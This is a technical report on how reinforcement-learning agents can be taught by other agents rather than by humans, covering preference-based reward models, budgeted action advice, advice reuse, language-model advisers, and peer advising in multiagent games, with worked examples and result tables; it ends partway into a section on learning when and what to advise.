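# Replacing human teachers with other agents in reinforcement learning

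## What a teacher supplies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Agents often need enormous amounts of practice, and for many tasks nobody has written a scoring rule that captures what people want.

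In this report, a teacher is any source, human or artificial, that helps an agent during training by giving advice or preferences. The agent being taught is the student. Some teachers are advisers, which suggest what the student should do, and others are judges, which say which of two behaviours is better. People can do both jobs, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have replaced them with other agents: trained players, fellow learners, scripted programs, search procedures and language models. How well a substitute works depends on what the person was supplying.

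### A car in a valley

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, is simple enough to illustrate all the terms. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the car's position and velocity. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) divides each of these into twenty bands, which gives 400 states. The car has three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right, or coast. Its reward is −1 for every step and 0 on reaching the top, so the quickest route earns the highest total. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. A good policy for this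 game is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward of taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for a little less; in this experiment, each step of delay multiplied them by 0.9. Suppose accelerating right would bring the car to the top in three steps. The rewards are −1, −1 and 0, so the Q-value of "right" is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0 = −1.9. If accelerating left would take ten steps instead, the Q-value of "left" is about −6.1, so the car should go right.

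The student does not start with these numbers. It has to estimate them, and one common procedure is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, set out as a correction after every step:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here γ is the discount (the 0.9 above) and α is the learning rate, which was 0.25 in the Mountain Car experiment. Until the car first reaches the hilltop by chance, every action in every state earns the same −1, so the rewards give no indication of which way to go. After that, information about the goal spreads backwards through the states one step at a time. A teacher who already knows how to reach the hilltop can save the student most of this wandering.

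### Four forms of teaching and their cost

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the student learns from the recording. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a demonstration as a trajectory, or run of behaviour, drawn from an expert's policy. In action advice, the teacher suggests an action for the student's current state. In scalar feedback, the teacher rates what the student has just done, often only as good or bad. In a preference, the teacher picks the better of two behaviours.

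Demonstrations, advice and scalar feedback differ in how much information they convey. Picking one action out of eight carries three bits, while a verdict of good or bad carries one. Najar and Chetouani found that methods that convey more also tend to require more of the teacher. Demonstration gives the teacher the most control, but it requires continuous attention and the ability to operate the machine, which rules out some people. An adviser only has to communicate, and can do so occasionally, but must know the right action in time to suggest it. Scalar feedback only requires the teacher to react, but the student must find the right action by itself before the teacher can praise it.

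Researchers disagree about how much a teacher must know. Bignold and colleagues held that a person giving ratings need not know the solution, only whether an action turned out well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that teachers need to know roughly what optimal behaviour looks like to give demonstrations or feedback on the value of individual actions, but not to judge outcomes. Mountain Car supports the second view, because anyone can see whether the car reached the top, but driving left, away from the goal, looks like a mistake even though it is often correct.

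Bignold and colleagues measured part of the effort required of human teachers. They recruited twenty university students with no experience of machine learning, explained the solution to all of them, and gave them half a second per step to press one of two keys. Ten suggested whether the car should go left or right. The other ten marked the car's last action as good or bad, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The students who suggested actions gave input on more than twice as many steps and were almost twice as accurate.

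The accuracy gap is far too large to be chance, but much of it may be due to the game. A suggestion to go right that arrives a moment late is usually still correct, because neighbouring states in the valley tend to share a best action. But a late "bad" is applied to the untrained car's next action, which may have been fine. The raters also leaned towards praise, with 66% of their marks positive.

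*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides more recent figures on preferences, from robotics. It compared twelve people who answered preference questions about a robot arm with twelve others who had guided an arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand-guided demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in such small samples, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was left out. The results are not good evidence that choosing between two behaviours was mentally easier than guiding the arm.

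In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds to make each comparison, but the work added up because each task used several hundred to several thousand comparisons.

### What counts as one agent teaching another

Not every transfer of knowledge between machines is teaching. Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Agents Teaching Agents*, define an instruction as information that a teacher communicates to a learner with the intention of accelerating its learning, and they attach four conditions:

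- it is specialised to the task at hand;
- the learner can interpret and assimilate it;
- it becomes available during training;
- the teacher devises it without detailed knowledge of the learner's internal representations and parameters.

A teacher can supply demonstrations, action advice or scalar feedback. A bonus that an engineer builds into the reward function does not count as teaching, because it is added before training begins.

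In inter-agent teaching, one agent gives another task-specific help during training, without access to its internal parameters. For example, a robot might show or tell a new robot from a different manufacturer what to do. Neither machine can read the other's parameters, so they need a shared channel and some way of translating between different sensors and motors. Copying one robot's memory into a new robot of the same line transfers everything at once, but it requires access to the internals of both machines. A robot that learned to grip cups for one job and uses the same grip in another is drawing on its own earlier knowledge. Da Silva and colleagues classify both of these last two cases as "single-agent transfer".

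Under this definition, the teacher may be a person, a reinforcement learner or another kind of program. Da Silva and colleagues assume only that the teacher is competent at the task, and it need not always be better than the student.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes teaching as a key feature of cooperative intelligence, because passing on useful knowledge creates more opportunities for joint gains. The paper also explains that teaching is hard to learn because a teacher's performance can be judged only after the student has learned something. An agent learning to teach may therefore wait a long time to find out whether a lesson worked.

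### From preferences to a reward

The student can use action advice directly when choosing what to do. A preference label records which of two behaviours a judge prefers. It is harder to use because the learning algorithm needs a number at every step, and the label only ranks the two behaviours. Christiano and colleagues solved this with a reward model, a neural network trained on preference labels to give any behaviour a numerical reward.

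To compare two clips, A and B, add up the rewards that the model predicts over the steps of each one. Call the totals R(A) and R(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, then gives the probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

If clip A totals 1.8 and clip B totals 0.7, the difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. With equal totals, it would be 0.5. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

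Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −[μ(A) × ln P(A over B) + μ(B) × ln P(B over A)]

If the judge chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the judge called a tie, both are one half. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the judge could not compare. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, if the judge picks A, and −ln 0.25, about 1.39, if the judge picks B. The correction to the predicted difference is proportional to the gap between the probability and the label. That gap is 0.25 if the judge picks A and 0.75 if the judge picks B, so the less expected choice produces a correction three times as large.

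This formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction when the clips are equally long. This is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output before using it. They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption lowers the 0.75 above to 0.725 and caps every prediction at 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

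The plain formula also assumes that the judge weighs everything relevant. In 2026, Merker and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each feature of the task its own weight in each question, with a weight of zero for features the person is presumed to have ignored.

Once the reward model exists, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on its output as if it were a game score. The judge does not have to watch everything the agent does; in the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

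### Skill at a goal, or the goal itself

Leike and colleagues separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Teachers can likewise supply a goal or the skill to reach it. In Mountain Car, the goal is fixed and the student already receives a reward for reaching it, so a teacher can add only skill, and the student might eventually succeed alone. When there is no reward function, the student can learn what the task is only from a judge's labels. Da Silva and colleagues' phrase about accelerating learning fits teachers who supply skill well, but it fits those who supply a goal rather badly, because without the labels the student would have no task to learn.

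The same form of teaching can define a task or help a student learn an existing one. From a demonstration, a student can copy the moves or try to infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Preferences can also serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes using them to define a backflip for a simulated robot, which took about 900 human comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and thought the result was less elegant.

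Enduro, an Atari racing game, shows both uses. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software version, the player must overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each day after that, or the game ends. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge clips by these normal aims, the student did better than a standard algorithm, A3C, that was trained on the true score. A beginner driving at random seldom passes another car, so it learns very little from the score, whereas the human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. This help with skill was replaceable, since DQN, another standard algorithm of the time, reached comparable results without it. The human-taught result also comes from a single run.

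The researchers then changed the goal to what they called even mode, in which the student was to avoid both passing other cars and being passed. They supplied roughly 1,300 comparisons themselves. After 4 million frames of play, the student stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, though changes in the background confused it. This behavior fails by the rules of Enduro, because a car that never overtakes misses the first day's quota.

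If the teacher had instead been an agent trained to maximise the score, it could still have taught a fair amount as an adviser. Driving level with another car requires knowing how to steer through bends, recover from a crash and catch up after falling behind, and the agent could have taught all of these. But its advice would have been wrong once the student drew level, because its Q-values are higher for pulling ahead than for holding speed.

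The researchers wanted the car to keep level with other cars, and a judge that compared clips by score would have taught the wrong goal. It would agree with the researchers that keeping level is better than falling behind, but it would also prefer overtaking to keeping level. Reversing its labels would teach the student to be overtaken. Keeping level falls in the middle of the scale, so neither the score nor its opposite ranks it highest. Collecting more labels from this judge would only fit the reward model more closely to the wrong goal.

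The racing agent could have taught car control while people answered only the comparisons that define driving level with other cars. This would presumably have taken fewer than 1,300 human answers, but Christiano and colleagues did not try it. An artificial judge could have taken over the remaining comparisons only if someone had first given it the goal of driving level, in code, examples or words.

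## Action advice from a trained agent on a limited budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how an agent that already plays a game well can teach a beginner when it can't give advice at every step. The teacher has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. It sees every state the student enters and every action the student takes. It has an advice budget of n, meaning that in n of those states it may tell the student which action it would take itself. The teacher cannot observe or change anything inside the student.

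The budget exists mainly because human players have limited patience for instructions. Torrey and Taylor hoped that agents would one day master computer games and then coach human players, which would save developers from building tutorials by hand. Some machines can also exchange only a few messages. Frequent advice might also slow the learning of a student that differs a lot from its teacher, and later experiments partly supported this concern.

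The teacher and student need to share only a set of actions. "Go left" means the same thing to a student that counts nearby ghosts and to one that measures the distance to them, whichever algorithms the teacher and student use to learn. Recordings of the teacher's experience would be harder to use, because the student would have to describe states exactly as the teacher does.

The students in these experiments used Q-learning or Sarsa, a close relative that bases its updates on the action the student actually takes next rather than the best one available. Both algorithms allow for occasional random moves, so a student can treat advice as a lucky random move. It takes the suggested action, sees what reward follows and updates its Q-values as usual. Torrey and Taylor started the Q-values low because, if they are too high, every untried action looks better than the one the student has just tried,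 and the student puts off repeating what the teacher suggested.

### Four ways to spend the budget

In early advising, the teacher gives advice in the first n states the student encounters, then stops. This is the baseline, and it makes sense because students know least at the beginning.

Importance advising holds advice back for states in which the choice of action matters. Games have calm stretches where any move will do and tense moments where one move wins and another loses. A trained agent can tell them apart by its Q-values: if all the actions in a state have about the same Q-value, the choice hardly matters. State importance is the gap between the highest and the lowest:

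I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Here Q is the teacher's Q-function, and the maximum and minimum are over the actions a available in state s. The teacher gives advice when I(s) is at least a threshold t. With t = 0, the rule is the same as early advising. The formula comes from Jeffery Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis, which applied it to the learner's own Q-values as a rough measure of the learner's confidence. A beginner's Q-values are mostly wrong, so the teacher's should be a better guide to how much the choice of action matters.

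In mistake correcting, the student announces its intended action before acting, and the teacher gives advice only if I(s) is at least t and that action differs from the teacher's choice. This requires an extra message at every step, which may not always be practical. Torrey and Taylor treated the method as an upper bound.

In predictive advising, the teacher guesses the student's next action instead of having the student announce it. After each episode (one complete run of the task, such as one game), the teacher trains a classifier on the states and actions it has just seen, then uses it to make these guesses in the next episode. The rule is otherwise the same. Some guesses will be wrong, because the student keeps changing as it learns and some of its moves are random.

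A small invented example shows how the four differ. A Pac-Man student comes to three junctions in a row and can go left or right at each. Left is always better. The teacher has a budget of two and a threshold of 100.

| Junction | Teacher's Q-value for left | Teacher's Q-value for right | I(s) | Student intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiet corridor | 1,510 | 1,500 | 10 | right |
| 2. Ghost on the right | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | left |
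| 3. Power pellet on the left | 1,490 | 1,290 | 200 | right |

With early advising, the teacher uses its two pieces of advice at junctions 1 and 2. One prevents a 10-point mistake, and the other tells the student to avoid a ghost it was going to avoid anyway. The teacher then has no advice left for junction 3, where the student loses 200 points.

Importance advising skips the corridor and spends its advice at junctions 2 and 3. The first of these is wasted, but the second saves the 200 points. Mistake correcting gives advice only at junction 3 and keeps one piece in hand. (If its threshold were 0, it would also have corrected the student in the corridor.)

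Predictive advising depends on how well the teacher predicts the student's actions. If every prediction is correct, it gives the same advice as mistake correcting. If the teacher wrongly predicts that the student will run into the ghost, it also uses advice at junction 2, as importance advising does. Wrongly predicting that the student will go left at junction 3 is a worse error, because the teacher then gives no advice at the only junction where it would have mattered.

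These savings are the teacher's own estimates, and they assume that the student will play as well as the teacher afterwards, which a beginner won't. State importance can also overstate the value of advice when there are more than two actions. If three actions are worth 1,000, 990 and 200, state importance is 800, but a student hesitating between the first two can lose only 10 points. Even mistake correcting would use advice here if the student chose the second action.

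### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

In this version of Pac-Man, eating a food pellet earns 10 points, a power pellet 50, and a ghost 200, though ghosts are edible only for a short time after the player eats a power pellet. A game ends when a ghost catches the player or after 2,000 steps. Random play earns about 250 points, and a perfect game would earn 5,600.

There are far too many states to list in a table, so the agents described them by features. One set had 16 features that counted objects at various distances, and agents using it levelled off at about 2,600 points. Agents using the other set, which had 7 carefully engineered features, reached about 3,800.

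The teachers had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, roughly half the number of steps in a single well-played game. Torrey and Taylor averaged the results of at least 30 students for each learning curve. They paused training every few games to test the student without advice or exploration, so the curves show only what the student had learned. They compared the areas under the curves, which mainly reflect how fast a student improves. They did not expect teaching to raise students' final performance.

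The results below are for teachers and students that all used Sarsa.

| Teacher's features | Student's features | Accuracy of action prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 79% | Mistake correcting and predictive advising level at the top, then importance, then early advising |
| 7 | 7 | 86% | Mistake correcting, then predictive, then importance; early advising no better than no advice |
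| 7 | 16 | 61% | All four helped; predictive slightly below importance advising |
| 16 | 7 | 86% | Only mistake correcting and predictive advising helped |

Mistake correcting was the best method overall, and predictive advising is the natural substitute when the student cannot say what it is about to do. More accurate prediction did not always bring predictive advising closer to mistake correcting. Predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting with the 16-feature students, where its predictions were 79% accurate, but did worse where they were 86% accurate. This is probably because the 16-feature students had a simpler policy to learn and gained from almost any advice, so wasting some of it mattered little.

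In the last row, the student has better features than its teacher and eventually outperforms it. The teacher's advice still helped at the start, and the best results came from spending the budget quickly, before the student overtook the teacher. When a strong teacher advised an equally capable student, spending the budget more slowly worked better. The best settings spread importance advising over 20 games, predictive advising over 60 and mistake correcting over 100. No teacher in these experiments made a student worse. Pairing a Q-learning teacher with a Sarsa student, or the reverse, also did no apparent harm, although Sarsa students gained more from advice.

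Mountain Car gave weaker results. The budget was 100, and a good run takes about 150 steps. Torrey and Taylor again used two state descriptions, here a coarse and a fine grid over position and velocity. Agents reached the same score with both, but took about 100 episodes with the coarse grid and 300 with the fine one.

Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have small advantages. Predictive advising did little better than early advising, and in some pairings no better. The teacher predicted the student's action correctly only 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three actions. It had between 1,024 and 2,048 features but only 150 to 500 examples from the previous episode. Older examples would have given it more data, but the student's behavior had changed since then. The game also has no single move that wins or loses, so the teacher gains less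 by waiting for an important state.

All of these comparisons slightly favor the methods that use a threshold. Early advising has no threshold to tune, but for the other methods Torrey and Taylor tried ten values for each teacher and reported the best one for each teacher-student pair. In Pac-Man, the best values ranged from 20 to 250. A teacher with a new student would have to guess the threshold, and a bad guess could leave most of the advice budget unused or use it up immediately.

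### Sparing the teacher's attention

A teacher using any of these methods has to watch the student until the budget runs out, even when it gives no advice. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, argued that this is unrealistic for people, and that sending every state to a machine can also require too much communication. They compared three arrangements in Pac-Man. In teacher-initiated advising, the teacher decides when to give advice, as in Torrey and Taylor's work. In student-initiated advising, the student asks for advice. In joint advising, the student asks for the teacher's attention, and the teacher looks at the state and decides whether to give advice.

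A student needs a rule for when to ask for advice. Amir and colleagues tried three rules, under which the student asked when the gap between its Q-values was large, when the gap was small, or when the state was unlike any it had seen before. A large gap suggests that the state is important. A small gap may mean that the student cannot decide, or that the choice matters little.

The students had the 7-feature set and had already played 100 games alone. Mistake correcting by the teacher, with a threshold of 200, did best. After 200 games of training with the teacher, its students averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher had to look at 72,382 states, while none of the student-initiated methods required it to look at more than 6,359.

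The best joint method let the student ask for advice when its own Q-values were far apart. The teacher then gave advice only if it also judged the state important and saw that the student was about to make a mistake. Students learned about as well as with constant supervision. The teacher looked at 64,711 states, 11% fewer, but teaching lasted 140 games instead of about 90. That trade-off would suit someone who is sitting in a self-driving car anyway and would prefer to check it less often, but not an expert visiting a laboratory, who would prefer to finish sooner.

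The saving was larger for students that had first practised for 300 games. For them, the teacher looked at 92,163 fewer states than under constant supervision, and teaching lasted only ten games longer. Students that asked at random half the time learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention than those that chose when to ask.

Besides speeding up learning, advice may help a student stuck in a bad habit reach a level that more practice would not. Amir and colleagues trained students in a maze without power pellets and then moved them to the normal game. Without advice, these students did not improve. They had already learned to give little weight to the features that involve power pellets, so they never discovered that eating one makes the ghosts edible. With advice, they improved quickly.

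State importance suits Pac-Man because one wrong turn can end the game. Amir and colleagues expected it to work less well in tasks where the student can undo most mistakes, such as mapping new territory.

### Asking where advice is new

Later students were often deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values and train it on random samples from a memory of past steps. Most work on advising them lets the student ask for advice, usually in states that are new to it or where its estimates are uncertain. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) pointed out in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* that novelty and uncertainty both fade as the student practises, even if it has received no advice. If the teacher arrives late, the student may have settled on a poor policy and no longer ask.

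Their student measures how new the advice would be, not how new the state is. It carries two extra neural networks with random starting weights. One never changes. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output, but only in states where the student has received advice. The error between them is therefore small in states like those and large elsewhere, and it sets the chance of asking:

chance of asking = error / η, up to a maximum of 1

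In one experiment η was 0.001, so an error of 0.0004 gave the student a 40% chance of asking for advice. A student that has practised for a long time without a teacher still has large errors everywhere, so it starts asking as soon as the teacher appears.

Ilhan and colleagues tested this in a small grid world of rooms and pits, where the student had 50 steps to reach a goal and each move had a one in ten chance of going astray. When the teacher joined only at step 25,000 of 100,000 training steps, students that relied on uncertainty or on how new a state was failed to learn from it. The student that tracked its past advice succeeded with an advice budget of either 5,000 or 50,000.

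They then used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with the teacher present from the start. Training lasted 1.5 million steps, with an advice budget of 50,000. The final scores were as follows.

| Game | No advice | Early advising | Advice novelty | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 11.3 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 29.3 |
| Breakout | 54.1 | 59.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 |
| Freeway | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
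| Seaquest | 5.1 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 146.6 |
| Space Invaders | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.1 | 146.1 |

Averaged over the games, advice novelty finished 20% above early advising, but nearly all of that gain comes from Breakout and Seaquest. The differences in the other three games are negligible. The older method, asking in new states, was close behind at 17%. The case for advice novelty therefore rests mostly on settings where the teacher arrives late. The table also shows two more examples of students outperforming their teachers, in Breakout and Freeway.

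When Ilhan and colleagues repeated the MinAtar experiments with a larger budget of 250,000 pieces of advice, enough for a sixth of all steps, students learned more slowly in several games. In Space Invaders, the area under the learning curve fell from 148 to 123 for advice novelty, slightly below the 125 for students with no teacher. A student that always follows a teacher's moves gets little experience of its own, including experience of its own mistakes. None of the methods used the size of the budget to decide whether a student should ask for advice.

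### Reusing old advice

All of these students use each piece of advice only once, so they may have to ask again when they return to a similar state. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) gives the student a second neural network that learns to imitate the teacher from the advice received so far. To judge whether a state resembles one in which the teacher gave advice, the student runs this network 100 times with some of its units switched off at random. The student can follow the network if the outputs vary little, and otherwise ignores it.

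The student used its whole budget of 10,000 pieces of advice at the start, which covered about 0.3% of its 3 million steps. After that, in half of the games, the imitator could replace moves that would otherwise have been random. In Pong, the final score was −2.8 without advice, 6.7 with early advising, and 13.4 when the student also reused advice. In Enduro, a racing game, reuse made learning faster but hardly changed the final score, and in Freeway it added little. Each result came from only three runs.

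The imitator generated 67,000 to 105,000 further actions from 10,000 pieces of advice. These matched what the teacher would have done 85% of the time in Freeway, 68% in Pong and 54% in Enduro. Learning sped up even in Enduro, where nearly half of the reused advice was wrong, because the advice replaced random moves.

*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, a sequel by İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), also uses the imitator to decide when to ask for advice. The student asks only where the imitator is unsure, so it does not spend its budget on advice it has already learned. The method, Advice Imitation and Reuse (AIR), also sets its own uncertainty threshold and keeps reusing advice long after the student has stopped exploring at random. The budget was 25,000 requests in 5 million steps, again over three runs. Compared with no advice, final scores rose from 1.0 to 11.8 in Pong, from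 3,155 to 3,814 in Q*bert and from 4,496 to 8,614 in Seaquest.

In Q*bert, most of the improvement over the earlier version came from reusing advice for longer, which raised the score from 2,359 to 3,764. Letting the imitator decide when to ask for advice then added 50 points, well within the variation between runs.

*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) retested AIR on the same five games, with ten runs each and slightly different training settings. The final scores better show how much advice helps.

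| Game | No advice | Early advising | AIR | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,133 | 1,117 | 1,098 | 1,556 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Pong | 6.1 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Q*bert | 2,679 | 2,054 | 3,508 | 3,705 |
| Seaquest | 5,748 | 8,132 | 8,569 | 8,178 |

The gains in Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest held up, though the one in Pong was about half as large. In Enduro and Freeway, advice made no real difference to the final score, although AIR students improved faster early on. In Q*bert, early advising left students worse off than no advice, as it had in 2021. AIR students also trailed the untaught ones there for most of training, averaging 610 points against 1,709 in the middle third, and pulled ahead only in the last third.

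Sahir and colleagues hoped to improve on AIR by letting students ask for advice when they were uncertain about their own Q-values. The students asked at different times than they did under AIR, but their scores were statistically no different.

More recent work has reused advice in tasks beyond games with a few buttons. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) includes a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 105 numbers and whose actions set eight joint torques. An earlier method sorted states into clusters and reused any advice given in the same cluster. For this robot, the standard way of choosing the number of clusters gave only two, so very different postures would share the same advice. The student in this paper instead compresses its last 16 states into a short code and looks for past advice with a similar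 code. It follows the stored advice only if the closest matches roughly agree.

Liang and Cruz found that advice from a trained agent improved learning early in training, especially on harder tasks and when the robot could not observe its own speed. But their adviser was available at half of all steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about tight budgets.

### Advisers that charge for each answer

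When the teacher is a large language model, every question takes time and costs money. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to teach a much smaller model to carry out tasks on websites. This is not action advice, because the teacher demonstrates the whole task after the student has failed, but the student must still decide when to ask. GPT-4o could do only 84 of the 125 tasks in one test, so some questions waste money. The student therefore records which of its failed tasks the teacher solved, and asks only if the new task resembles those.

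This, together with a method for training on only the most useful steps, cut calls to the teacher by 22.6% on average. Zhang and colleagues described the success rates as comparable, which is fair on average, but the results varied between training methods. On the 125 tasks, one method went from 37.5 successes to 40.5 while calls fell from 87 to 65. Another dropped from 44.5 successes to 40.5 with a smaller reduction in calls.

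Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, returned to advice on single actions. Their students learned to follow short instructions in a grid world called BabyAI, with small Qwen language models as advisers. Before each possible call, the student predicts what the adviser might answer and how much that answer would improve the student's performance. It asks only if a cautious estimate of that benefit is large enough to justify the call.

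On a task that involved walking to an object, students that never asked for advice averaged 0.093, where a perfect score would be close to 1. Those that asked at nearly every step made about 3,400 calls over 60 episodes and did worse, at 0.056, because the adviser's poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving. Students that asked selectively made 75 calls and reached 0.122. This gain was small but real over 20 runs, and it had largely faded by episode 500 in a longer experiment.

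Shihab and colleagues tested whether the timing of the calls mattered by giving other students the same number of calls to use at the start, as in Torrey and Taylor's early advising. The selective students did not do detectably better than these students on either task or with either adviser. On the second task, advice brought no benefit, yet the selective students still used about 60 calls.

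## Agents that teach one another while they learn

Agents that start learning together can help one another even though none of them is an expert. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) describes three situations in which a learner's advice is likely to be useful. The learner may have explored states that are new to a teammate, practised for longer than a newcomer, or used a learning algorithm that suits the task better. The same agent can therefore receive advice at one step and give it at the next.

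Learning from peers adds two problems. The agents have to work out which of them has learned more about the current state, and this changes during training. They also have to keep mistakes from spreading, because a student that follows bad advice may later pass it on. State importance alone doesn't help much, because it is calculated from Q-values, which are unreliable early in training.

### Confidence from visit counts

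Da Silva and colleagues had each agent judge its confidence by how often it had visited a state. Before acting, an agent asks its teammates for advice with probability

P(ask) = (1 + a)^(−√n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and a is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. An agent always asks in a new state. The probability falls to 44% after 4 visits, 13% after 25 and less than 2% after 100.

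A teammate that receives the request checks its own experience of that state and answers with probability

P(answer) = 1 − (1 + g)^(−C)

The constant g works like a, and C is the teammate's confidence. In a version called AdHocVisit, g is 0.5 and C is log₂ m, where m is the number of times the teammate has visited the state. In AdHocTD, g is 1.5 and C is √m multiplied by the state's importance according to the teammate's Q-values. AdHocVisit works with any learning algorithm, while AdHocTD needs Q-values.

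Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it. If an agent asks for advice and several teammates answer, it takes the action that most of them suggest. If nobody answers, it acts as it would have anyway and keeps its budget.

Suppose three attackers, A, B and C, are learning football. A has the ball in a state it has visited 4 times. B has visited the same state 64 times, and C has visited it twice. B and C both estimate a gap of 0.2 between the values of their best and worst actions.

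| Teammate | Visits | Chance of answering, AdHocVisit | Chance of answering, AdHocTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 64 | 1 − 1.5^(−6) = 91% | 1 − 2.5^(−1.6) = 77% |
| C | 2 | 1 − 1.5^(−1) = 33% | 1 − 2.5^(−0.28) = 23% |

A has a 44% chance of asking. Suppose it asks, B suggests a pass, and C does not answer. A passes the ball and updates its Q-values from the result. A's budget for receiving advice and B's budget for giving it both fall from 1,000 to 999. On A's next visit, its chance of asking will be 40%.

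If B's Q-value gap had been 0.02, its chance of answering under AdHocTD would have been only 14%. Voting also can never overrule a bad adviser in a team of three, because the student gets advice from at most two teammates. For example, C sometimes answers after only two visits, and if it disagrees with B, the vote is tied.

Da Silva and colleagues tested the method in Half Field Offense, a simplified robot football game. Three attackers learned from scratch against a goalkeeper that used the strategy of the 2012 RoboCup 2D champions. The player with the ball could shoot, dribble, or pass to the nearer or farther teammate. The whole team earned 1 point for a goal and lost 1 point when the ball left the field or the goalkeeper caught it.

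Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 runs. From episode 1,400 on, AdHocTD teams scored in significantly more test episodes than teams without advice, and they used less than 40% of their budgets. AdHocVisit had a significant advantage only between episodes 1,400 and 1,900 and again after episode 4,000.

The experiment also gave direct evidence that bad advice can hold a team back. In one comparison, a fixed teammate taught each attacker, using Torrey and Taylor's importance advising while still learning. From about episode 100 to episode 750, these teams did worse than teams without advice, and by the end of that period they had used up their whole advice budget. When the teachers used mistake correcting instead, the budget lasted longer, but the extra advice was also misleading and the teams finished with a lower scoring rate. Including one previously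 trained attacker did not prevent the early harm, because the other two still gave bad advice.

### Replacing the counts in neural networks

Visit counts help little when there are so many states that an agent rarely sees the same one twice. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) replaced them with the pair of random networks that they later used to measure advice novelty. Here the second network learns from every state the agent trains on, so its error falls as a type of state becomes familiar. An agent asks for advice when this error is above 10, gives advice when it is below 3, and does neither in between.

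The test was a 10-by-10 grid in which three agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible. In one experiment, the team combined an untrained agent with one that had practised for 10,000 episodes and another that had practised for 20,000. After 10,000 more episodes, advice made almost no difference. The team scored 0.87 without it and 0.88 with the best advising method, on a scale where 1 is perfect play.

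In another experiment, each agent had practised with landmarks and starting positions in different parts of the grid, so each had learned something the others had not. Early advising raised the final score from 0.86 to 0.89 and the area under the learning curve by 7%, both statistically significant gains over ten runs. Importance advising had no lasting benefit.

İlhan and colleagues suspected that deep learners also absorb advice slowly, because recent advice is only a small part of the large memory they train on. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) raised the related problem that a student in a noisy environment may not master an action by performing it once. They found that students that reused earlier advice did significantly better than those taught by existing methods without reuse.

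### Learning when and what to advise

In the methods above, researchers choose the rule for giving advice, and advisers always suggest what they would do themselves. In a team, this can be bad advice. If two agents must go to opposite ends of a corridor, an agent heading left should usually tell its teammate to go right.

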